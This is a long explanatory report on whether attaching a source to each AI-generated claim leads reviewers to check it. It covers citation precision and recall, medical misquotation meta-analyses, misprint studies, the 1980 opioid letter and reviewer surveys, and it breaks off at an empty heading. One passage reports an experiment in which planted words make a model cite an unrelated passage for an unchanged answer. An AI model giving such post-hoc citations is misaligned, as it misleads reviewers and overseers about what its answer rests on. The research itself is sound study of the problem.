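# Does attaching a source to every AI claim lead reviewers to check it?

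## What is statement-level provenance, and what counts as checking it?

Statement-level provenance is a record, attached to each claim in a text, of the source offered in support of that claim. Its most familiar form is a small numeral or link after a sentence. AI systems that answer questions from the web or from a user's documents now routinely produce such records, and the usual argument for them is that a person can then check the answer. Whether people do check is an empirical question. It matters most for reviewers, meaning anyone whose job is to judge a text before others rely on it, such as peer reviewers, editors, lawyers, analysts, and people who oversee an AI system. Ordinary readers have no such duty, so evidence about them should be applied to reviewers with some caution.

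### A source for each claim

A reference list at the end of an article shows which works the author cites, but not which sentence relies on which work. A link at the end of each paragraph is more specific, but a paragraph can contain five claims and the link may support only one. AI answers have the same problem. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence through AI systems, points out that one response may mix a claim that the retrieved evidence supports with one that goes beyond its source and another that contradicts a tool's output. A single link for the whole answer does not show the reader which of these claims is supported.

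Even when every sentence has its own link, it can be unclear which claims the link covers. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, treated each sentence as one statement but acknowledged that this was imprecise. They noted that a sentence saying cups can be made of glass or plastic contains two claims, and that a citation placed after two statements may apply to both or only to the second.

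It also matters how precisely the link points into the source. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on AI text generation with evidence. In 62 percent of them, the citation comes directly after the claim, but 43 percent cite whole documents, 40 percent cite paragraphs and only 12 percent cite single sentences. So a citation can be attached to a specific claim and still leave the reviewer a long document to search. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more precise system. For each sentence it writes, it records the source document, the sentence within that document, and whether the new sentence quotes the source, compresses it or draws an inference from it.

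### How AI systems attach sources

In the most common method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for relevant passages and gives them to a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot), which then writes an answer that cites them. According to Google's documentation for its Gemini models, the model determines whether a search would help, issues the queries, processes the results and writes the answer. The service then returns the answer with a web address for each stretch of text. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, covers documents supplied by the user. The software splits them into sentences and returns each cited piece of the answer with the exact passage and its position. In a simple example from the documentation, "the grass is green" is returned with characters 0 to 20 of a two-sentence document.

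A system can also start with a finished text and find sources that match it. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a tool that takes a text by a human or a machine and up to 200 reference passages, pairs each sentence with passages that support it, and computes a support score between 0 and 1. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 58 percent of the approaches that draw on outside evidence retrieve it before writing, and 18 percent find sources afterwards.

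"Provenance" ordinarily means origin, which can mislead here because a source may support an AI's statement without being its origin. *ContextCite* (2024) separates contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a model to write a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) make nearly the same distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, where a citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the model relied on that source.

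Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a model's citation can change while its answer stays the same. They asked a small open model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article on Ledger. They then pasted four words of the model's answer into a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage. On three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, the model switched its citation to the passage with the planted words for 9 to 15 percent of its claims.

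That is a serious fault for someone debugging the system, even if the new source fits the claim. A reviewer who wants to know whether a claim has backing mostly needs support, and from here on "provenance" means support.

### Exists, supports, true

In an invented example, an AI system writes that road deaths in the town of Harnsey fell by 40 percent after the council lowered the speed limit. The sentence has a link to the council's 62-page road safety report. A reviewer could want to know three things about this sentence, and people often confuse them.

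Suppose an AI claims that deaths fell by 40 percent and cites page 41 of a report. A reviewer can check whether the report exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. A model can invent a plausible title, but a quick search will usually expose it. If page 41 gives a 40 percent fall in serious injuries and doesn't mention deaths, the source is real but does not support the claim. This is a misquotation, or in the older literature a "quotation error". The claim might still be true, if police records that nobody cited show the same fall in deaths. The claim could also be false even if page 41 fully supports it, for example because a clerk lost a month of records.

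*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions for testing AI agents, includes an audit that first checks whether a cited paper exists and then whether it supports the claim. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, also treats a source's reliability separately from its support for a claim.

A true claim can cite a passage that is available to read but does not support it. In a worked example from Google Cloud, the sentence "It was released in 1997", about the film *Titanic*, cites a passage that gives no release year. The only date in the passage is 1912, when the ship sank. Another passage in the same example does give the release date, and the support score for the whole answer is 0.99.

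A source can also support a claim only in part, and researchers classify partial support differently. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), a study of automated citation checking, counts a citation as a major error if the source is unrelated to the claim, covers the topic but doesn't address the claim, or states the opposite. It puts partial support, as when a writer generalises beyond what the source shows, in a separate category. Google Cloud is stricter and treats a sentence as ungrounded if it names the right founders of Google but gives the wrong founding year. Error rates from studies with different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

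### Citation precision and citation recall

Liu and colleagues measured support across a whole answer with two scores. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited sources, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Both scores depend on whether an ordinary person would affirm the sentence "According to the cited webpages, ..." with the statement filled in.

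Precision has a wrinkle. Suppose an answer lists two benefits of cycling, better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, with a different page cited for each. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but the pair does, and it would be odd to mark both as failures. So the formula is

precision = (F + P) / N

where N is the number of citations, F the number that fully support their statement, and P the number that support part of a statement which no single source covers but the cited sources jointly do.

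Citation recall and precision can differ widely. An answer that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. In one of the paper's examples, an answer has three fully supported statements and eight citations, of which only three count as supporting, so recall is 100 percent and precision is 37.5 percent. The paper also combines the two scores using their harmonic mean, which is about 55 percent for this answer.

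Precision determines how often a reviewer who checks citations will find a bad one. At 95 percent, about one in twenty citations opened at random will be bad. Low recall means that many claims would fail a check, however careful the reviewer was. Both measure the text and don't show whether anyone checked it. Because the test begins "According to the cited webpages", a claim that accurately repeats a false page still gets the top score.

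### The steps of a check

In this report, checking means opening the source, finding the relevant passage and comparing it with the claim. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), which develops a questionnaire on the subject, uses a broader definition of verification that includes checking cited references, consulting experts and cross-referencing outside material. The last two are good habits, but a person can do both without opening the attached source.

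In the version of the Harnsey example where page 41 is about serious injuries, a reviewer has to complete six steps to stop the error.

1. Notice the source. The reviewer must see that there is something to open, and a phrase like "according to official figures" can pass for a source when no link comes with it, a distinction that Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, measured in conversation logs.
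2. Open it. The link may be dead or behind a paywall; *DEER* has a separate category for checks that fail this way. Hovering over a numeral to see that the address belongs to a town council is not opening, and neither hovering nor clicking is yet a check.
3. Find the passage. With a link to page 41 this takes a moment. With a link to the whole report it may take a quarter of an hour, and the reviewer may settle for the summary.
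4. Compare. A reviewer who scans for "40 percent" will find it and may stop there, one line short of the word "injuries". If the claim is an inference from the source and not a quotation, comparing means redoing the reasoning.
5. Judge. Having seen the mismatch, the reviewer must decide whether it is an error or loose wording.
6. Act on the result. That means correcting the sentence, querying it or rejecting it. A reviewer with a deadline can know that a sentence is wrong and let it through.

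Each step requires something different of the reviewer (attention, access, patience, subject knowledge, some willingness to object), so a reviewer who succeeds at one may fail at the next. The losses also compound. If reviewers had an 80% chance of completing each step after completing the one before, only about 26 of every 100 misquotations would be corrected.

Measuring one step therefore cannot replace measurements of the others. The opening rate, the share of attached sources (or of answers with sources) that people open, covers only the second step. The catch rate, the share of unsupported claims that reviewers flag, is much closer to what matters. Measuring it requires knowing which claims are unsupported, and the cleanest way to know is for experimenters to plant seeded mismatches, which are claims deliberately paired with sources that do not support them.

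### Trust, reliance and two hypotheses

Following human-factors research, Biswas and Lin distinguish trust, an attitude towards a system under uncertainty, from reliance, which is what a person does with the system's output. Overreliance is acting on an output that is wrong. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that matches each claim in an AI answer to evidence in scientific papers. Researchers who used it trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but they still relied on its text. A questionnaire about trust would not have measured that continued reliance.

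One hypothesis is that attaching sources makes checking easier, so reviewers do more of it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation from an AI system improves decisions only so far as it lets a person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. Deciding whether a way through exists takes a long search, but if the system highlights a path, a person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) frames the idea as weighing effort against benefit. Overreliance should fall where an explanation makes it easier to engage with a difficult task, and stay the same where it saves no effort. An attached source seems likely to help, since the reviewer no longer has to find one, but a 62-page report takes much longer to check than a highlighted path. Fok and Weld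 count a source as truly verifiable when it is a short extract from a trusted text that settles a factual question by itself.

The rival hypothesis is that sources reassure reviewers, who then check less. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, start from the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust as "anti-monitoring", in which trusting a mechanic means leaving them alone with the car. They predict that being able to check an answer raises trust in it even if nobody does, partly because a citation suggests that somebody else stands behind the claim. On this view, seeing the link is enough to raise trust, so a placebo citation, one that looks normal but has nothing to do with the claim, should reassure people too.

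Companies offer the feature both to help users check answers and to build trust. Anthropic promises exact passages "so you can verify answers". Google mentions verifiable sources, but describes the benefit of citations as "Build user trust by showing the sources".

The hypotheses make opposite predictions about how much reviewers will check, but both mechanisms could operate at once. The same link could help a doubtful reviewer check faster and lead a satisfied one to move on without checking. Comparing sourced with unsourced claims is also difficult, because a reviewer who gets a claim with no source cannot check it in the strict sense but can still look for evidence. If attached sources replace that search, reviewers might open more sources while scrutinising the claims less.

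### The defence from checkability

A source may be useful even if few people open it, because anyone can check it. Liu and colleagues, who borrow the term "verifiability" from Wikipedia's content policy, hold that every statement about the outside world should have a source, even the statement that the Pope is Catholic, so that readers can verify any they choose. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, want AI systems that run experiments to record each claim together with its evidence. They call such a record "a stable handle for review" and "not a guarantee of truth". A reviewer can use it to go straight to a few high-risk claims without reading thousands of log entries.

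Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, give a more formal reason. In their model, a supervisor has a limited budget for verification. If verifying a claim would exceed that budget, the supervisor observes the same thing whether the AI system had grounds for the claim or made it up. A source that brings verification within the budget lets the supervisor distinguish the two cases for the claims it covers.

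The defence is reasonable, but it relies on assumptions that hold better for human publishing than for AI answers. A human author who misquotes a source risks embarrassment, and so has a motive to take care even if few readers check. Nothing comparable applies to a language model unless its developers build source checks into training or testing. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct final answers, and found their citations no more faithful than those of the model they were trained from, though the comparison could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, included correct provenance in the reward.

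The defence also depends on many people reading the same text. If each reader independently has a 1 percent chance of opening a given source, the chance that at least one of 200 readers opens it is about 87 percent, and on Wikipedia that reader can correct the page for everyone else. When an AI system writes an answer for one person, the chance stays at 1 percent unless somebody deliberately samples such answers and checks them.

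## How accurate are scientific citations, and do authors read what they cite?

Since the 1980s, researchers have checked whether the sources cited in scientific papers support the claims attached to them. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the reference numbers in medical texts "may be no more than the trappings of credibility".

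Such a study can't show whether an author who misquoted a work read and misunderstood it or never opened it, so researchers have had to use other evidence, including misprints and surveys.

### How a misquotation study works

In a typical study, researchers choose a few journals in one medical specialty, draw references at random from recent articles, obtain each cited work and compare it with the sentences that cite it. In the better studies, two specialists do this independently and then settle their disagreements.

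They also grade the errors they find. In a major error, the source does not support the claim at all. Mogull gives examples. One paper stated that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer and cited an article that deals only with treatment. Another stated that the blood lead levels of its human subjects were below those usually linked to kidney failure. It cited a rat study in which kidney trouble had persisted after blood lead returned to normal.

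Minor errors leave the gist intact. For example, an author writes "42 patients" where the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients, or reports no link between retinol in the blood and cancer where the original study covered only breast cancer. Some studies also count secondary quotations, in which the author cites a review article for a finding first reported elsewhere. The claim may be accurate, but a reader who opens the review finds another citation instead of the evidence.

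Deciding whether a citation is accurate takes judgement, so it matters whether two raters agree. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) found seven studies that reported agreement as kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.73, which is good. Agreement on minor errors can be much lower. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) mentions a study of surgical journals where it was only 0.26. The figures for major errors therefore deserve more trust than the totals, which include minor errors.

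### About one citation in six

Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 medical studies with 32,074 quotations, published between 1984 and 2022. They estimate that 16.9 percent of quotations are wrong in some way (95 percent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0). Major errors make up 8.0 percent of quotations (6.4 to 10.0), minor errors 7.8 percent (5.7 to 10.5), and secondary quotations 5.3 percent. These figures don't add up to the total because not every study reported every category.

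Error rates vary widely between studies. The prediction interval, the range where the result of one more such study would probably fall, runs from 5 to 46 percent. Part of the spread seems to come from the choice of journals. Mogull compares two studies of orthopaedic journals, done a year or two apart, that found error rates of 34.2 and 17.9 percent. For the two journals that both studies sampled, though, the rates were close: 22.8 and 20.0 percent for one, 15.8 and 16.2 percent for the other. However, a journal's prestige is a poor guide to its error rate. Baethge and Jergas found only a weak correlation (−0.25) between impact factor and error rate.

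In an earlier study, Baethge judged 21 percent of wrong citations to be highly important to the citing paper's message, 74 percent to be of intermediate importance and 5 percent to be negligible. But Baethge and Jergas concede that there is little firm evidence about how much misquotation harms science, and a paper with a wrong citation can still reach a correct conclusion.

They also found no change over time. Their regression line is almost flat, with a slope of −0.002 a year on the log-odds scale, and they conclude that error rates have stayed constant for forty years. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the confidence interval for the slope runs from −0.03 to 0.02. Over the 38 years from 1984 to 2022, a slope at the lower end would cut the odds of an error by about two thirds, and a slope at the upper end would roughly double them.

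Still, papers became much easier to look up during these years, as online access replaced trips to the library. If access had been the main obstacle to accurate citing, we would expect some visible improvement, but the studies show none.

### The dispute over the denominator

Jergas and Baethge's earlier figure, published in 2015, was much higher. They pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4 percent of references had a problem and 11.9 percent had a major one. At that rate, an article with 50 references would have about six with major problems.

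Mogull objected that most of the underlying studies divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references. A quotation here is a place in the text that cites a source, and a reference is an entry in the list at the end. The two counts differ because authors often cite the same reference several times. One study found a reference with 13 quotations, and in the four studies that reported both numbers, there were 1.66 quotations per reference.

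The citation error rate depends on whether errors are divided by references or by quotations, meaning the individual times those references are cited. Mogull's totals from 15 studies include 804 errors among 3,337 references, or 24.1 percent. Dividing the same errors by an estimated 5,535 quotations gives 14.5 percent.

Baethge and Jergas accepted the point, and for their 2025 review they estimated the number of quotations in the 22 studies that had reported only references. Applying the same correction to the 28 studies in their 2015 review lowered its error rate from 25.4 percent to 17.0 percent. The apparent improvement between the two reviews therefore comes from the change in calculation rather than from authors becoming more careful.

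| Review | Studies | All errors (95% interval) | Major errors | Mostly counted per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | 25.4% (19.5–32.4) | 11.9% | reference |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 | 14.5% (10.5–18.6) | 9.4% | quotation, partly estimated |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | 16.9% (14.1–20.0) | 8.0% | quotation, partly estimated |

(Mogull leaves out secondary quotations wherever the original data allow it. The 9.4 percent follows from his count of 521 major errors.)

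The correction assumes that raters examined all 166 quotations per 100 references and recorded every error, but five of the ten studies Mogull corrected didn't do this. One looked at only the first quotation of each reference, or 100 quotations per 100 references, so dividing by 166 makes its error rate too low. The other four recorded only the worst error for each reference, which exaggerates the share of major errors. This should also make the total error rate too low, since a second wrong quotation of the same reference is counted as a quotation but not as an error, although Mogull thinks it may push his estimate up.

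Some evidence suggests that the correction goes too far. In the 2025 review, error rates averaged 12.7 percent in studies where the number of quotations was estimated and 21.5 percent in studies that counted them. Baethge and Jergas take this gap as a sign that their overall figure is conservative. But the one study in Mogull's set that drew quotations directly from the text, and so needed no correction, found an error rate of 14.4 percent. Plausibly, roughly one in seven to one in five quotations contain an error, and roughly one in twelve to one in eight contain a major one.

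### Outside medicine

Other fields have fewer studies, and their results look similar. Jergas and Baethge describe an ecology study of 306 references, of which 7.2 percent did not support the statement, 11.1 percent were ambiguous and 5.6 percent led only to another paper that cited the evidence. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) reports an audit by Cobb and colleagues of 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals. About 19 percent left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the earlier research altogether.

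To study the problem on a scale that human raters couldn't manage, Chen and her co-authors collected about 13 million sentences, each reporting a finding from a single earlier paper. For each sentence, a program searched the cited paper's results and conclusions for the closest match and scored the pair from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). Using only the closest match makes the method generous to the citing author. Most scores clustered around 3.5. These scores can't be turned into an error rate, and Chen and her colleagues warn that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a miscitation, since an author may have good reasons to summarise or generalise.

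The scores are more useful for comparisons. Authors reported findings more faithfully when they cited their own work, recent work, work from their own field, or papers that anyone can read for free, and less faithfully when the first author was more senior. The result for free papers is a correlation, but it suggests that access makes at least some difference, which does not fit well with the flat trend in medicine.

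Chen and colleagues also tested for a "telephone effect", in which a claim changes as it passes from paper to paper. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and year, that cited the same claim from the same original. In each pair, one paper also cited an intermediary that had itself cited the original. These papers scored 0.06 points lower for fidelity on a scale from 1 to 5, and they tended to score lower still when the intermediary had been unfaithful to the original. The difference is tiny, and citing an intermediary doesn't prove that anyone relied on it, but the result is what we would expect if some authors pick up claims second-hand.

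### Counting misprints

In *Read before you cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how often authors copy citations from other papers. Physics citations consist largely of numbers, which people sometimes mistype. If each author had typed the reference from the original, their misprints would mostly differ. When dozens of papers give the same wrong page number, most of their authors must have copied it from someone else's reference list.

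Their main example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints. The most common wrong page number appeared 78 times.

Call the total number of misprints T and the number of distinct ones D. The first author to make each misprint may have been working from the original, and Simkin and Roychowdhury give all 45 of them the benefit of the doubt. The remaining T − D authors repeated an existing misprint, so they copied. As a first estimate, the share R of citers who consulted the original is

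R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

Some of the 45 were probably copiers too, because a person who copies a reference can also mistype it. Simkin and Roychowdhury address this in *An introduction to the theory of citing*, a popular version from 2006, by estimating how often a citation is copied. On average, later authors repeated each misprint (196 − 45) / 45 ≈ 3.4 times. Someone who copies a reference can't see whether it contains a misprint, so correct citations should be copied just as often. Each citation taken from the original then has about 3.4 copies, counting copies of copies, and the share taken from the original is 1 / (1 + 3.4), which is 0.23 again.

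One adjustment remains. Some copies acquire a new misprint on the way and no longer look like copies. With N for the total number of citations, the corrected formula is

R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D) = (45 / 196) × (4,104 / 4,255) ≈ 0.22

The paper has had only a limited number of citations in which misprints could spread, and correcting for this as well lowers the estimate to 0.17.

Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005) extended the method from one paper to twelve. The simple ratio of distinct to total misprints ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, and pooling all twelve papers gives 248 distinct misprints among 914, or 27 percent. Simkin and Roychowdhury then simulated the process a million times for each of a range of values of R. Assuming that R was the same for all twelve papers, their best estimate of it was 18 percent, with a 95 percent probability that it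 was below 34 percent. Their data are consistent with that assumption, but all twelve papers are famous works of physics by a handful of authors.

Critics raised several objections to the counting, and the 2005 paper tries to put a number on each.

- Some misprints are likelier than others, so two people could make the same one by chance. The first paper had dismissed this with a bad calculation, claiming that a four-digit page number with one wrong digit can go wrong in 10,000 ways. The right number is 36. The later paper assumes about fifty likely misprints per reference. Chance would then produce about four copies of any given misprint, which is still nowhere near 78.
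- Authors repeat their own mistakes from one paper to the next. Allowing for shared authors raises the simple estimate for the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper from 23 to 29 percent.
- The citation database introduces errors of its own. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 supposedly misprinted citations in the original articles and found that 16 were in fact correct.

None of these changes the picture much. It is hard to look at 78 identical wrong page numbers and doubt that copying was common.

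### Copying a reference and not reading the paper

Simkin and Roychowdhury's finding became famous as the claim that 80 percent of authors don't read the papers they cite, which their evidence doesn't show. They encouraged the claim by writing in the abstract of their first paper that only about 20 percent of citers read the original. A Slashdot discussion had the title "Scientists Don't Read the Papers They Cite", and people still repeat the 80 percent figure.

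A misprint in a citation is evidence of where the author got the volume and page number, but an author can read a paper closely and still copy the reference from a colleague's list. The first paper calls this rare because typing a reference from the original takes no more effort than copying one. That is true only if the author has the original at hand at the time. The 2005 paper makes the weaker claim that the link between copying and not reading "can not be rigorously proved" but is the simplest explanation.

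Their definition also errs in the opposite direction. In a footnote to the first paper, "reader" includes anyone who consulted a trusted source for the reference, such as a well-used database, so an author who copied the correct details from a database without opening the cited paper would count as having read it. Nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

Even if copying a citation did mean not reading the paper, 20 percent would be the wrong figure for the literature as a whole. It is an estimate of R, the probability that an author consults the original after finding it in another paper's reference list, so it leaves out authors who come across the paper directly. Those authors hardly affect the result for a paper with 4,000 citations, but they matter a lot for one with ten. Simkin and Roychowdhury's own estimate for a typical body of physics papers is about one third. They do have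 good evidence that, among citations of a dozen celebrated papers, perhaps 70 to 90 percent took their bibliographic details from somebody else's list.

Misprinted words are better evidence than misprinted numbers, because someone with the original open would probably notice them. The 2005 paper describes a study by Hoerman and Nowicke of a passage from a book by Ortega. Two sociologists had quoted the passage with three distortions, and six of seven later papers that cited them and quoted the passage reproduced all three. This comes much closer to showing that the authors never looked at the source, but the sample is only seven papers.

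In their 2015 meta-analysis, Jergas and Baethge calculated that indirect references account for less than one sixth of all quotation problems, but this figure does not set an upper limit on how often authors copy citations. It counts only cases in which an author openly cites a review instead of the original study. An author who takes a claim from a review and copies the original study's details from its reference list appears to have cited the study directly. If the claim is right, the raters will mark that citation as correct.

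Authors can cite a paper accurately without reading it. Suppose they do read only 20 percent of what they cite, and that all of the roughly 17 percent of citations that are wrong are among the unread ones. About 63 of every 80 unread citations would still be right, because the paper an author took the citation from usually got the claim right. A mostly accurate reference list therefore doesn't show that anyone checked it. Reading a paper doesn't guarantee an accurate citation either. Jergas and Baethge suspect that authors sometimes see what they would like to see in the papers they read.

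### Asking the authors

Simkin and Roychowdhury joked that a personality test could use "Do you read all of the papers that you cite?" as a trick question to catch liars. For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) wrote in 2018 to corresponding authors who had published papers in 2015 and asked each about two specific references. They received answers from 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 references.

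Authors said that 54 percent of these references had a minor or very minor influence on their research choices. The lowest option meant that the paper would have been very similar without the reference. Many citations therefore provide support or context, though an author can still read such a work carefully.

The survey also asked "How well do you know this paper?" on a five-point scale. An earlier version of the study, Teplitskiy and colleagues' *Status drives how we cite* (2020), gives the wording and the results. The average answer was 3.07, where 3 meant knowing all the findings, data and methods and some of the limitations. At most a quarter of the answers were at the bottom of the scale, "only familiar with main findings". Taken at face value, these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that four out of five citers never open the source.

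There are good reasons not to take this result at face value. The scale had no option for "I have not read it", and the survey displayed the cited paper's abstract before asking the question. Authors who didn't remember a reference went straight on to the next one, and only 15 percent of those invited finished the survey. Teplitskiy and colleagues did test whether people were giving answers that made them look good. They showed a random group how often each reference had been cited, reasoning that people who wanted to look good would then claim more influence from prestigious papers, and found no such effect. But this test didn't check whether people exaggerated how well they knew a paper in order to appear well read.

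The answers about timing are more informative because they compare one reference with another. Authors knew the references they found before a project began about a point better than those they found while drafting the manuscript. They found roughly four in ten references after the early stages of the work. By the drafting stage, authors often already have a claim and are looking for a source to support it.

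The misprint model implies that authors are more likely to have consulted a little-cited paper, since fewer of them could have found it through someone else's reference list. In the survey, however, authors knew highly cited papers slightly better, by about 0.12 points for each tenfold increase in citations. If the survey result is right, authors were, if anything, more likely to have read the famous papers in the misprint study than other papers they cited. But people may also feel familiar with a famous paper because they have seen it described so often.

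### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick titled "Addiction rare in patients treated with narcotics". According to Becker's *BMJ* editorial, the letter concerned 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had received narcotics. Porter and Jick found four cases of addiction among those nearly 12,000 people, according to JournalFeed's *How A 5-Sentence NEJM Letter Caused the Opioid Epidemic*. They had no data on people who take opioids at home for months or years for back pain.

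In 2017 Pamela Leung, David Juurlink and colleagues published an analysis of 608 citations of the letter. According to the Daily Beast, 439 of the citing articles (72.2 percent) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and 491 (80.8 percent) did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Citations rose sharply after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. One citing author, quoted by CBS News, wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

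The check would have been easy, because anyone who could find the letter could read it in a minute. The title may help explain why the error was missed. It does not mention the hospital, so an author or reviewer who looked up the reference and read only the title would have found apparent confirmation.

A misquotation study also might not have treated the omission as serious. Dropping the restriction to hospital patients is the same kind of error as turning "breast cancer" into "cancer", which the medical literature grades as minor. A rater could reasonably call it major, since the letter gave no support for claims about long-term use. But the example shows that these grades are based on a claim's wording and don't measure the damage done when people act on it.

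How much damage this letter did is uncertain. In a passage quoted in WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets*, Leung and colleagues wrote that they "believe" the pattern of citation "contributed" to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries. Counting citations can't establish more than that. JournalFeed overstated their analysis, much as others had overstated the letter, by writing in the title of its summary that the letter "caused" the epidemic.

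The letter is also not a typical reference. People studied it because it had been miscited, and both meta-analyses exclude studies of a single source for this reason. Other single-source studies have also found high error rates. Of 32 references to one paper on anaesthesia, only 13 agreed with it completely, and 53 of 150 references to an article on hand surgery contained a major error.

### What carries over to AI answers

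In all these studies, a human author chose the source, usually in a field they knew, and put their name on the result. AI systems arrive at citations differently enough that their error rate needs to be measured separately, so the 17 percent figure shouldn't be used to predict it. Their failures can also be different. A copied reference with a misprint still leads to a real work, unlike the invented references that have begun to appear in recent papers.

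Journal citations also help the checker less than the most precise AI citations, because they name a whole article instead of highlighting a passage. The neglect of journal references therefore doesn't show that reviewers will neglect a highlighted passage. But the opioid letter is a reason to doubt that this difference matters, since the whole letter was barely longer than a passage.

The problem of second-hand claims applies almost unchanged to AI citations. Baethge and Jergas point out that AI may simply repeat misquotations already in the written record. Suppose an AI system answers a question about painkillers and cites one of the 439 articles that used the 1980 letter as evidence that addiction is rare. A reviewer who opens the article will find the claim stated plainly, so the citation passes the check for support. The error is in the article's use of the letter, which the reviewer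 has no particular reason to check.

The role of other people's scrutiny may also carry over to AI claims. Most of the misquotations in these studies appeared in peer-reviewed research articles, so the error rates mostly count errors that remained after authors, co-authors, reviewers and editors could have opened the source. The rates don't show whether those people checked the sources or how many errors they caught before publication.

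## Do professional reviewers check the citations in front of them?

Researchers have asked reviewers what they check and counted the errors they miss. The fullest study based on reviewers' own accounts is *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It covers artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction (HCI), two fields of computer science where the leading conferences review papers much as journals do in other fields.

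### What conferences tell their reviewers

Fang and colleagues began with the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six conferences: CHI and CSCW in HCI, and AAAI, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML in AI. Most tell reviewers to judge whether a paper explains how it differs from earlier work. None explains how to judge whether a citation supports the claim next to it.

Only ICLR tells reviewers to look anything up. It asks them to consult "any related work and citations that will help you comprehensively evaluate" the paper. Fang and colleagues later describe this as encouragement to examine whether citations support their claims, which overstates it. A reviewer could follow the instruction by reading two background papers to understand the submission, without checking any claim against its source. The search also relied on keywords such as "cite" and "reference", so it could have missed a general instruction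 to check that claims are well supported.

### What twelve reviewers said

The researchers then interviewed 12 reviewers, half from each field, whom they found through their own contacts. Seven were PhD students. The interviewees called citations important but said they looked up only a few.

One reviewer said that a paper might have a hundred citations but only three to five that really matter. These tend to be papers that the authors compare their work with or use to argue that there is a gap in the research. Citations in background sections mostly went unchecked if the text around them sounded reasonable. Another reviewer looked up references mainly to learn something, and "not to check if that reference is right". A third thought checking the literature was the author's job. Several said they could judge citations only in fields they knew, and one estimated that an outsider can't verify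 90 percent of them.

This is mostly a sensible way to review a paper. If the comparison with the best existing method is wrong, the paper may have no contribution left. A wrong background sentence rarely changes the result, but other authors may copy it.

Some interviewees had recently become more suspicious. One said that people now use AI to generate their reference files, which seemed to have caused a lot of problems at ICLR.

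### Which citations reviewers check most

Fang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at CHI 2026 or AAAI 2026, and kept 203 responses from people with reviewing experience. Respondents rated the importance of seven types of citation. They also rated how thoroughly they usually verify each type when they don't know the cited work, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "nearly always."

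The analysis compares each type with background citations. The table shows odds ratios converted from the published coefficients. A figure of 3.6 means that the odds of a higher rating were 3.6 times those for a background citation.

| Type of citation | Importance | Thoroughness of checking |
|---|---|---|
| A method the paper uses | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Data for comparison | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| A theoretical equation the paper uses | 2.3 | 2.2 |
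| Other relevant work | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Work the paper criticises | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Other data or information | 1.6 | no clear difference |

The last row is a little worrying. It would include, for example, a paper that takes a disease's prevalence from an earlier study. Reviewers considered such citations somewhat more important than background citations but did not report checking them any more thoroughly, even though a single figure is often among the easier things to check against a source.

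Few respondents said they verify nearly all unfamiliar citations, whatever the type. AI researchers reported putting more effort into checking than HCI researchers did, but not checking more thoroughly. Years of reviewing experience made no measurable difference.

### Obstacles, guidance and the help reviewers want

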